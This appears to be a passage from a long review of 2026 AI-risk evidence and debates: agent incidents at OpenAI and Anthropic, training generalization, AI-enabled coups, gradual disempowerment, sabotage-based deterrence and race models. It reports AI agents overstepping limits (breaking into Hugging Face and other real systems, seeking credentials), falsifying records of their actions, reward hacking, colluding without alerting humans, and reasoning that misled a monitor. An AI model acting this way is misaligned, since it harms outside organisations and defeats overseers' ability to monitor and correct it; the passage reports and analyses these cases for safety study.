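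Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
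| Help other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, they support the premise about resources, since two-thirds of the agents sought access useful for many purposes, though nobody had given them a goal of gaining power. The agents showed less interest in self-preservation, and some took risks that ended their own runs to get information for the others. LeCun could point to this as a sign that the agents had no survival instinct, but it also fits Russell's account, in which staying switched on matters only as a means to something else.

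Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Scruples occasionally changed what agents did. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. But in about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. This fits Russell's reply much better than Brooks's objection.

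At least 20% of the agents showed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in doing so in small tests. The reasoning the investigators saw was about deceiving the automatic scorer. They found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to deceive people, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* reached a similar conclusion.

These findings about motive are less certain than the facts of the attack. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also set the dates they examined, which excluded the later break-in to its own systems. It could also remove confidential details from their report.

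People regained control slowly and with some luck. On 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running, and investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day, but OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI had earlier chances to act, since one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages in late May. When an alert on 27 June pointed to the same behaviour, on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company as part of an investigation into the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

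### Four break-ins by Anthropic's models

The OpenAI disclosure prompted other companies to review their own records. On 30 July Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The company later found a fourth case, from January. In each case, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly left the connection open when setting up the test.

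In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a real security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that none of this was real.

Anthropic at first mostly accepted such statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its mind in September, after its researchers reran the model from points in the transcript with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model admitted more readily that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence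 in whatever way let it continue, and called the behaviour reckless.

The other models behaved differently. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded it was a complete replica, and stopped its attack when it discovered the mistake. Stopping may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission to attack, because the company shared its name with the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

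Anthropic found no attempt in any of the four cases to conceal the model's actions, work with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing as serious. The company was judging its own products, but it has given METR access for an independent investigation.

### Whether the models or the set-ups were to blame

Better set-ups would have prevented the damage. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if its partner had isolated the tests properly. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also reports that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

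However, a faulty set-up only gives a model the chance to misbehave. Anthropic built simulations of the incidents and tested several models in them.

| Simulated situation | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm outside the scope of a faulty test | about 80% | about 30% | about 30% |
| Attempt to break out of the test environment | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on an imitation of Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

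Models in the same situation behaved very differently, so differences between the models must also matter. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards attacked the imitation Hugging Face in 38% of runs. One real incident also occurred without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and still took a series of unauthorised actions.

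Both explanations involve training, because a company's training set-ups help form its models' aims. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Cheating of this kind and unauthorised communication between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. OpenAI suspects that the communication grew out of training that rewarded agents for working together.

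OpenAI therefore appears to have unintentionally taught its agents some of the habits they later used against Hugging Face. This is good evidence for the premise that people can't train goals exactly. The Mythos 5 case is less clear because Anthropic found milder forms of the same biased reasoning during training, but no sign that they became more common as it went on.

None of these models showed a lasting aim of its own that conflicted with people's interests. They pursued assigned tasks, or other agents' tasks, with too little regard for anything else. A machine can be dangerous without wanting power, as in Wiener's example, where the machine was only trying to win the game.

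### How far training in good conduct carries over

Companies can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need good conduct learned in training to carry over to new situations, and some of it does. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test built from fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised scores on that test but didn't improve results in separate audits.

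That last result is a problem for the plan to fix faults as they appear. The obvious fix, training a model on the situation in which it failed, can remove the symptom but leave similar faults elsewhere. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible if teaching a model the reasons for good conduct generalizes better than training the conduct itself, but the evidence for that comes mostly from one company's experiments on its own models.

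Partway through training Mythos 5, Anthropic tried a set of exercises that included impossible tasks and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Staff worried that the exercises were making the model lazy and found a version trained without them more pleasant to use, so the company released that version. It now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers started from the same midpoint and trained a version on a larger set of such exercises. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the most biased. The average score fell from about 5.2 at the midpoint to 2.8 with the exercises, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The training helped in situations that it had not covered exactly, but much of the bias remained.

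Bad behavior that a model learns in training can also spread to other situations. Anthropic cites its own experiments in which models that learned to cheat in flawed training exercises went on to misbehave seriously elsewhere.

Tests may not reveal which habits have carried over. Anthropic's newer models did harm less often in the simulations, but whenever they did, they had first stated that the situation was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to know what they would have done in a real situation. A model's explanations can also mislead the systems that monitor it. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the real incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about half.

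The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warned of this problem in February, before the summer's incidents came to light. The report, guided by more than 100 experts, classes loss of control as a risk from malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. It found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

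The attack on Hugging Face gave governments better evidence than they had in February. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees but adds that it "might be the last one we get".

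## How power among people and states could shift

Machines that did exactly what their operators asked could still change who holds power. A small group could use the machines to seize a government. Ordinary people could slowly lose influence because governments and companies no longer needed them. One state could also get so far ahead of its rivals that they would attack to stop it from extending its lead.

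### Coups with few people

People plotting to overthrow a government need soldiers to hold the capital, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the country running, and any of these people can refuse. In August 1991 the attempt to depose the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that if machines could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, plotters would no longer need their cooperation, and a very small group could seize power even in an established democracy.

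People already in office would have the simplest route to seizing power. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the president, and could describe each step as a way to save money. The head of an AI company would need more deception, such as training a model to be secretly loyal to its maker. Military robots running on that model could pass every security test and still act against the government later. If the model also helped build its successors, it could train them to have the same loyalty.

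Exclusive access to powerful systems is dangerous even without hidden loyalties. A few executives or officials might have AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. They could use it to gain power step by step until a coup was possible. Chan and colleagues warn that such a group could use the AI to persuade key decision-makers.

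| Risk factor | Who could exploit it | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Machines loyal to one leader | Heads of government, military commanders | Rules for government use of AI, several independent suppliers |
| Secretly loyal machines | Heads of AI companies | Independent audits for hidden loyalties |
| Exclusive access to powerful systems | Company leaders, senior officials | Sharing access among several institutions, outside oversight of AI companies |

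The safeguards have weaknesses. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so auditors would have to examine how a company trained a model as well as how the model behaves. Sharing powerful systems prevents a monopoly but gives more people the chance to misuse or leak them. Oversight can also be used to gain power. Chan and colleagues point out that a government with a badly designed power to slow AI research could hold back every company except a favourite.

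Nobody has yet staged a coup using machines in place of soldiers, and machines that match people only at mental work could not hold a capital city. A government would first have to buy large numbers of armed robots, which legislators and journalists would probably notice. Seizing power through exclusive access to advanced AI would give less warning, because hacking and persuasion do not require a visible army.

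### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

If human refusal has been a check on rulers, engineers could try to build the same check into machines. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that in high-stakes settings such as government, AI agents should serve their operators only within the law and refuse orders that would break core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Earlier legal scholars imagined translating a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read laws as written and reason about what they mean.

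The proposal asks a machine only to refuse, not to resist. An agent that declines to arrest a judge leaves the decision with people, but if it fights the government to protect the judge, it has taken power for itself.

The law is often unclear during an attempted coup, when both sides may claim to be the lawful government. If an AI agent waits for a court to decide which side to obey, the court becomes the next target. Rulers may also change the law to permit what they plan to do. In 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliament's consent, and a machine that followed only the letter of the law might have obeyed the laws that followed. Anyone who controls a model can also retrain it, so training it to obey the law is a safeguard only if there are limits on who may alter it.

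Machines also lack the variety of a human army. Suppose a coup needs ten military units to obey, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If the units are instead ten copies of one model that all make the same decision, the chance is 80%. Buying systems from several suppliers would restore some independence, as long as the suppliers' models did not share faults.

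### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a coup. It argues that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and states also need human labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and fairly willing to cooperate. Machines that did the work better would remove that need. They would also weaken deliberate steering, since a strike achieves little if the employer can manage without the strikers.

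Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, which gives businesses a strong reason to make what people want. But that spending depends largely on wages, so if labour's share of income fell towards zero, the economy could grow quickly while serving people less and less. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative disempowerment", in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of resources, from "absolute disempowerment", in which they can no longer afford necessities because machines make more profitable use of land and energy. Restrepo's argument that workers as a group can't lose doesn't rule out absolute disempowerment, because it fails when land and materials are scarce.

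States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and obedience to the law. The need for skilled workers and motivated armies gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Taxes on AI companies could replace much of the revenue that now comes from people, and machines could replace police and soldiers. If machines also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need a machine's help to understand their rights.

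The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities, which limited the damage, but this limit would not apply to ideas that AI systems produce and spread among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Accounts of it spread online and entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in unrelated models. But the harm was small, and AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent such behaviour, so the case also shows people correcting a fault.

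Governments might protect people from the economic changes by taxing AI and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. This might not leave citizens powerless. Many pensioners today live largely on public money and do no paid work, yet democratic politicians court them because they vote. But it is unclear whether votes would still influence governments that no longer needed anybody's work, taxes or military service.

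Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies and states that insist on human decisions to lose to competitors that don't. The pressure to hand decisions to AI is stronger where keeping humans involved is a bigger disadvantage. A country could probably keep human judges without much harm to its economy, but one that insisted on human pilots might lose a war. According to Kulveit and colleagues, nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the whole process. They suggest at least measuring it, for instance by tracking how many major business decisions AI makes.

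### The comparison with oil states

In what political scientists call rentier states, the government already lives on income that few citizens help to produce. A ruler with oil has less reason to pay for schools, because educated citizens add little to the state's revenue, and citizens who pay little tax have less to bargain with. The "intelligence curse" is the idea that AI would have the same effect on a larger scale. Governments would tax a few AI companies instead of millions of workers, and they wouldn't need many people to staff the army or the ministries. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A steep rise in that share would be one sign that the change had begun.

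Rentier states, which live largely off income from natural resources, can treat their people very differently even when their incomes are similar. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 a person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt push autocrats to provide public services, as happened in Oman. If they are right, AI that watched and policed the population could remove that pressure by removing the threat of revolt.

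Norway is the best-known success. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per inhabitant. The country was a stable democracy with working courts and a critical press long before it found oil, and that order seems to matter. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. This gives established democracies some reason for hope, and a good reason to strengthen their institutions before machines can do most work.

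But only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from oil, and the state still needs its workers, soldiers and officials. No rentier state has ever been able to do without people altogether. Norway shows that strong institutions can survive a windfall, but not that they would survive if citizens became economically unnecessary.

The comparison may also exaggerate the profits from AI. An oil field stays valuable without new inventions, whereas an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its competitors. If competition kept AI cheap, much of the gain could go to customers or to owners of land and energy. Countries without large AI companies may have little AI profit to tax. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) sees an unlikely but serious possibility that human-level AI would radically concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. He thinks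 AI could instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### Whether people would let it happen

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues leave out serious opposition. He argues that these scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People threatened by a new technology organise against it, others organise to defend it, and their conflict can change the outcome. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

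Jedlička adds that belief that human-level machines are close could cause a political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", whether or not the belief is true. In the same way, a rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause a run that makes it fail, even if its finances were sound.

The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. One of their examples is the tobacco industry, which did this for decades. But many countries eventually restricted smoking, so the example supports both sides. Jedlička shows that opposition is likely, but not that it would succeed or stay peaceful. It is probably most likely to succeed while employers and armies still need people.

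### How a short lead could become decisive

Rivalry between states could shift power much faster. Suppose one state is four months ahead of another when it automates its AI research, and its progress immediately becomes ten times faster. By the time the second state automates its own research four months later, the leader has made another 40 months' worth of progress at the old pace. The second state is still four months behind, but the gap in ability has grown from four months' worth of ordinary progress to 40. Real research would speed up more gradually, and only if shortages of compute or other resources didn't hold it back.

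Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe how a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than others could copy or counter them. It might even make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. They point out that Russia would not feel safe just because the United States promised to use superintelligence peacefully. A state that feared domination would therefore have a reason to attack while it still could. Even allies might want to stop the project if they thought its builders could lose control of it.

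This danger depends more on whether a rival believes the lead would be decisive than on whether it would be, so a government could start a war over a breakthrough that was never going to happen.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to manage this danger, called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM). It is named after mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers won't attack each other because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities, which would give the state chances to back down along the way. The strategy also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

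The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres are hard to hide underground, most AI companies have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt.

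The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, tests the plan against seven conditions for successful deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025) and finds it weak on most of them. Its main objection is that states would not know when to act. Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research as the "red line" that would trigger sabotage, but automation arrives gradually, as it has at Anthropic, and a foreign spy would have to judge when it had become dangerous. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain them. MIRI calls this circular, because states would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

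Sabotage might also only delay a project, because developers can return to a saved copy of a damaged model. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept going.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a problem with the incentives. A state that gives up its project loses the project, which is also what it loses if its rivals destroy it. It may as well try. A simple formula shows what deterrence would require. Let V be the value of winning, p the chance that sabotage stops the project and C the cost of trying, including any punishment. Giving up is worth 0, and going ahead is worth

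(1 − p) × V − C

Suppose a state values winning the AI race at 100 and expects to lose 5 by trying. Going ahead is worthwhile unless sabotage has more than a 95% chance of working. If rivals also threaten punishment that raises the expected loss to 60, any chance above 40% is enough to deter the state. Rivals therefore need either near-certain sabotage or the threat of punishment that reaches beyond the AI project, and such punishment is more likely to start a war. If the state fears that a rival will win, it values giving up at less than 0, which makes it even harder to deter. MIRI concedes that cautious leaders might stop sooner than this calculation implies.

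Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop the race. A state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and it would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons without defining "devastating", and nobody has brought down the American power grid. The lack of such an attack is weak evidence that vague threats deter, since attackers may have held back for other reasons.

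Their most persuasive reply is that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. But they also want governments to become more accepting of sabotage against superintelligence projects, which would make it easier to justify an attack based on a mistaken report.

David Abecassis, another critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, thinks automated research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. The illustrative 17-month calculation based on Chan and colleagues' formula would fit their view.

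Other proposals would make attacks less useful or less tempting. MIRI prefers to draw red lines much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of compute. These activities are easier to see, but enforcing the red lines would delay the benefits of advanced AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience, which would leave rivals less to gain from an attack. This conflicts with MAIM, which works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. If resilience made projects safe from attack, rivals would be less tempted to strike first, but they would also find it harder to stop a bid for dominance.

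### What could keep power spread out

All these fears assume that someone can keep a large advantage in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt a single state could, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Wildeford makes the broader case against MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. A Lawfare article argues that new weapons have always spread quickly to other states able to build them, and that digital technology is even easier to copy. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that models with downloadable weights, which anyone with suitable computers can run, were about four months behind the best closed models.

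These are good reasons to doubt that a lead would last if research continues at today's pace. They are less convincing if research accelerates sharply, since a four-month delay could then cover several years' worth of ordinary progress. Access to a model also gives some people far more power than others, because a citizen who downloads one can run a few copies, while a company or government with large data centres can run millions. Widening access to counter concentrated power also makes it harder to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists, which is another part of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy.

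Some advances could make attack harder. Chan and colleagues suggest that better AI could improve stability in fields where defence has the advantage. In computer security, AI can help defenders find and fix faults, but it can also help attackers exploit them. Defence is harder in biology, because a virus spreads by itself while a vaccine has to reach each person. States may gain more from coping well with AI than from having it first. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption matter as much as the gains. A country that develops advanced AI after its rivals could still overtake them by handling those problems better.

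Chan and colleagues want each country's government to buy AI tools that help its branches check one another, and to publish information about the AI systems its officials use. They also want citizens to get capable systems early enough to detect and challenge unlawful acts. Such a system might read every contract a ministry signed and find the illegal ones within hours. A court would still have to rule against the ministry, and the police, whether human or machine, would have to enforce the ruling.

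## Who is building it and who decides whether to go on

The experts polled at Oxford in 2011 gave industry, academia and the military about equal chances of building HLMI first. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded only that a large organisation was more likely to do it than a small project. By late 2026 three companies were ahead. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). No university or military is known to have a comparable model.

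### Why so few organisations can compete

Cost is the main reason companies are building it, rather than universities or militaries. In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. No university could sign such contracts. The American or Chinese military might find the money, but it would also need chips, data centres and researchers that companies already have.

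The commitments also make it harder to stop. A company that pauses training still has to pay for its computers, although it can use them to serve customers in the meantime.

Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download them. The best of these models come from Chinese companies. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) describes an American alternative. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests. These developers trail the leaders by months, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. If the three leading companies stopped, the others could keep going and might catch up.

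In the Oxford poll, people who thought an open-source project was more likely to come first also tended to expect an extremely good outcome (a correlation of 0.64). The poll had only 35 respondents, and the correlation may only reflect a general optimism that influenced both answers.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

Even a company that takes the danger seriously may neglect safety if it fears that a rival will finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

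A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε (epsilon) raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. It also loses ε/n, because it might have won anyway and now runs a greater risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

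s = μ/(e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ at 2, e at 1 and five teams, s is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With two teams it is zero.

All five teams would prefer that everyone chose complete safety. Each now has a one-in-five chance of winning and a 40% chance of success if it wins, which gives it an expected value of 0.08. If all five chose complete safety, that would rise to 0.2. But a team that secretly broke such an agreement would gain more than it lost, so the others would need some way to check that it was complying.

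The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know about each other. The table shows this chance, calculated using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ set to 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

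In this model, disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity between them, and more knowledge of each other's capabilities. When everyone's capability is public, the leader knows the size of its lead, Δ (delta). To overtake, the second team has to set its safety below the leader's by at least Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), where s is the leader's safety and e is the level of enmity. The second team therefore gains by overtaking if s is above Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety no higher than that. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

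In some cases, though, sharing information lowers the risk. With μ at 1 and e at 0.5, two teams that know only their own capabilities face a 56% chance of disaster, and sharing what they know cuts it to 42%. Adding teams can also help when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

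The model describes a single race that one team wins outright, in which precautions only slow a team down. It fits less well if coming second is nearly as good as coming first, if small accidents teach everyone to be careful, or if customers pay more for safer products. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a "Race to the Top" partly offsets the race to the bottom. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. This is one executive's account of his own company, but it describes a real incentive that the model omits.

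The model could also be too optimistic, because its teams treat a disaster as a total loss, whereas a real company might expect other people to bear much of the harm.

### When the least cautious actor decides

Removing the rivalry would not remove the problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want the common good, any one of whom can take a step that affects everyone. If each follows their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best. Suppose building a certain system would be a mistake, and each of ten actors independently has a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one does is

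1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

With three actors it would be 27%. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner often overpays because everyone else valued the item less. Similarly, the first company to build a dangerous system may be the one that most underestimated the danger.

The 65% figure assumes that the ten actors make their mistakes independently. AI companies read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their mistakes probably overlap. If all ten always reached the same conclusion, the chance would be only 10%. The calculation also applies only to actors who can afford to build the system, which at present excludes nearly everyone. If an actor knows the risk and goes ahead for profit, better judgement won't help, and the race model describes the situation more accurately.

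Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which an actor gives weight to others' decisions to hold back. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't clearly support the principle, a point Bostrom and colleagues concede. Having many actors who can each act alone can also benefit society. If a step is good but each of ten actors has only a 10% chance of daring to take it, there is still a 65% chance that somebody will. Conformity is more attractive when a mistake would be permanent, since society can usually recover from a bad idea it can abandon.

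### What companies have promised

Companies have the most direct power to stop, because they can decline to train or release a model. Several have adopted safety frameworks, written policies on what dangerous abilities to test for and what safeguards to add if a model has them. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards but did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model. OpenAI wrote and applied the framework, and can change it.

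It is unclear how much authority the people who carry out such policies have. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report and OpenAI's reply, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The newspaper has not withdrawn its story. In both accounts, separate senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI adds that they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither account shows whether Jain could block a release that the company's leaders wanted.

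Companies have nevertheless slowed down, somewhat to their own disadvantage. In August OpenAI said it was slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*). It paused the training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei has said that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

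Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and the real delay would be shorter because older models could continue the research during each wait. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. That would add up to 12 to 18 months over six generations. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a "first small step".

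### A shared limit and how to measure it

A company that slows down alone risks losing its place to a less careful one. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

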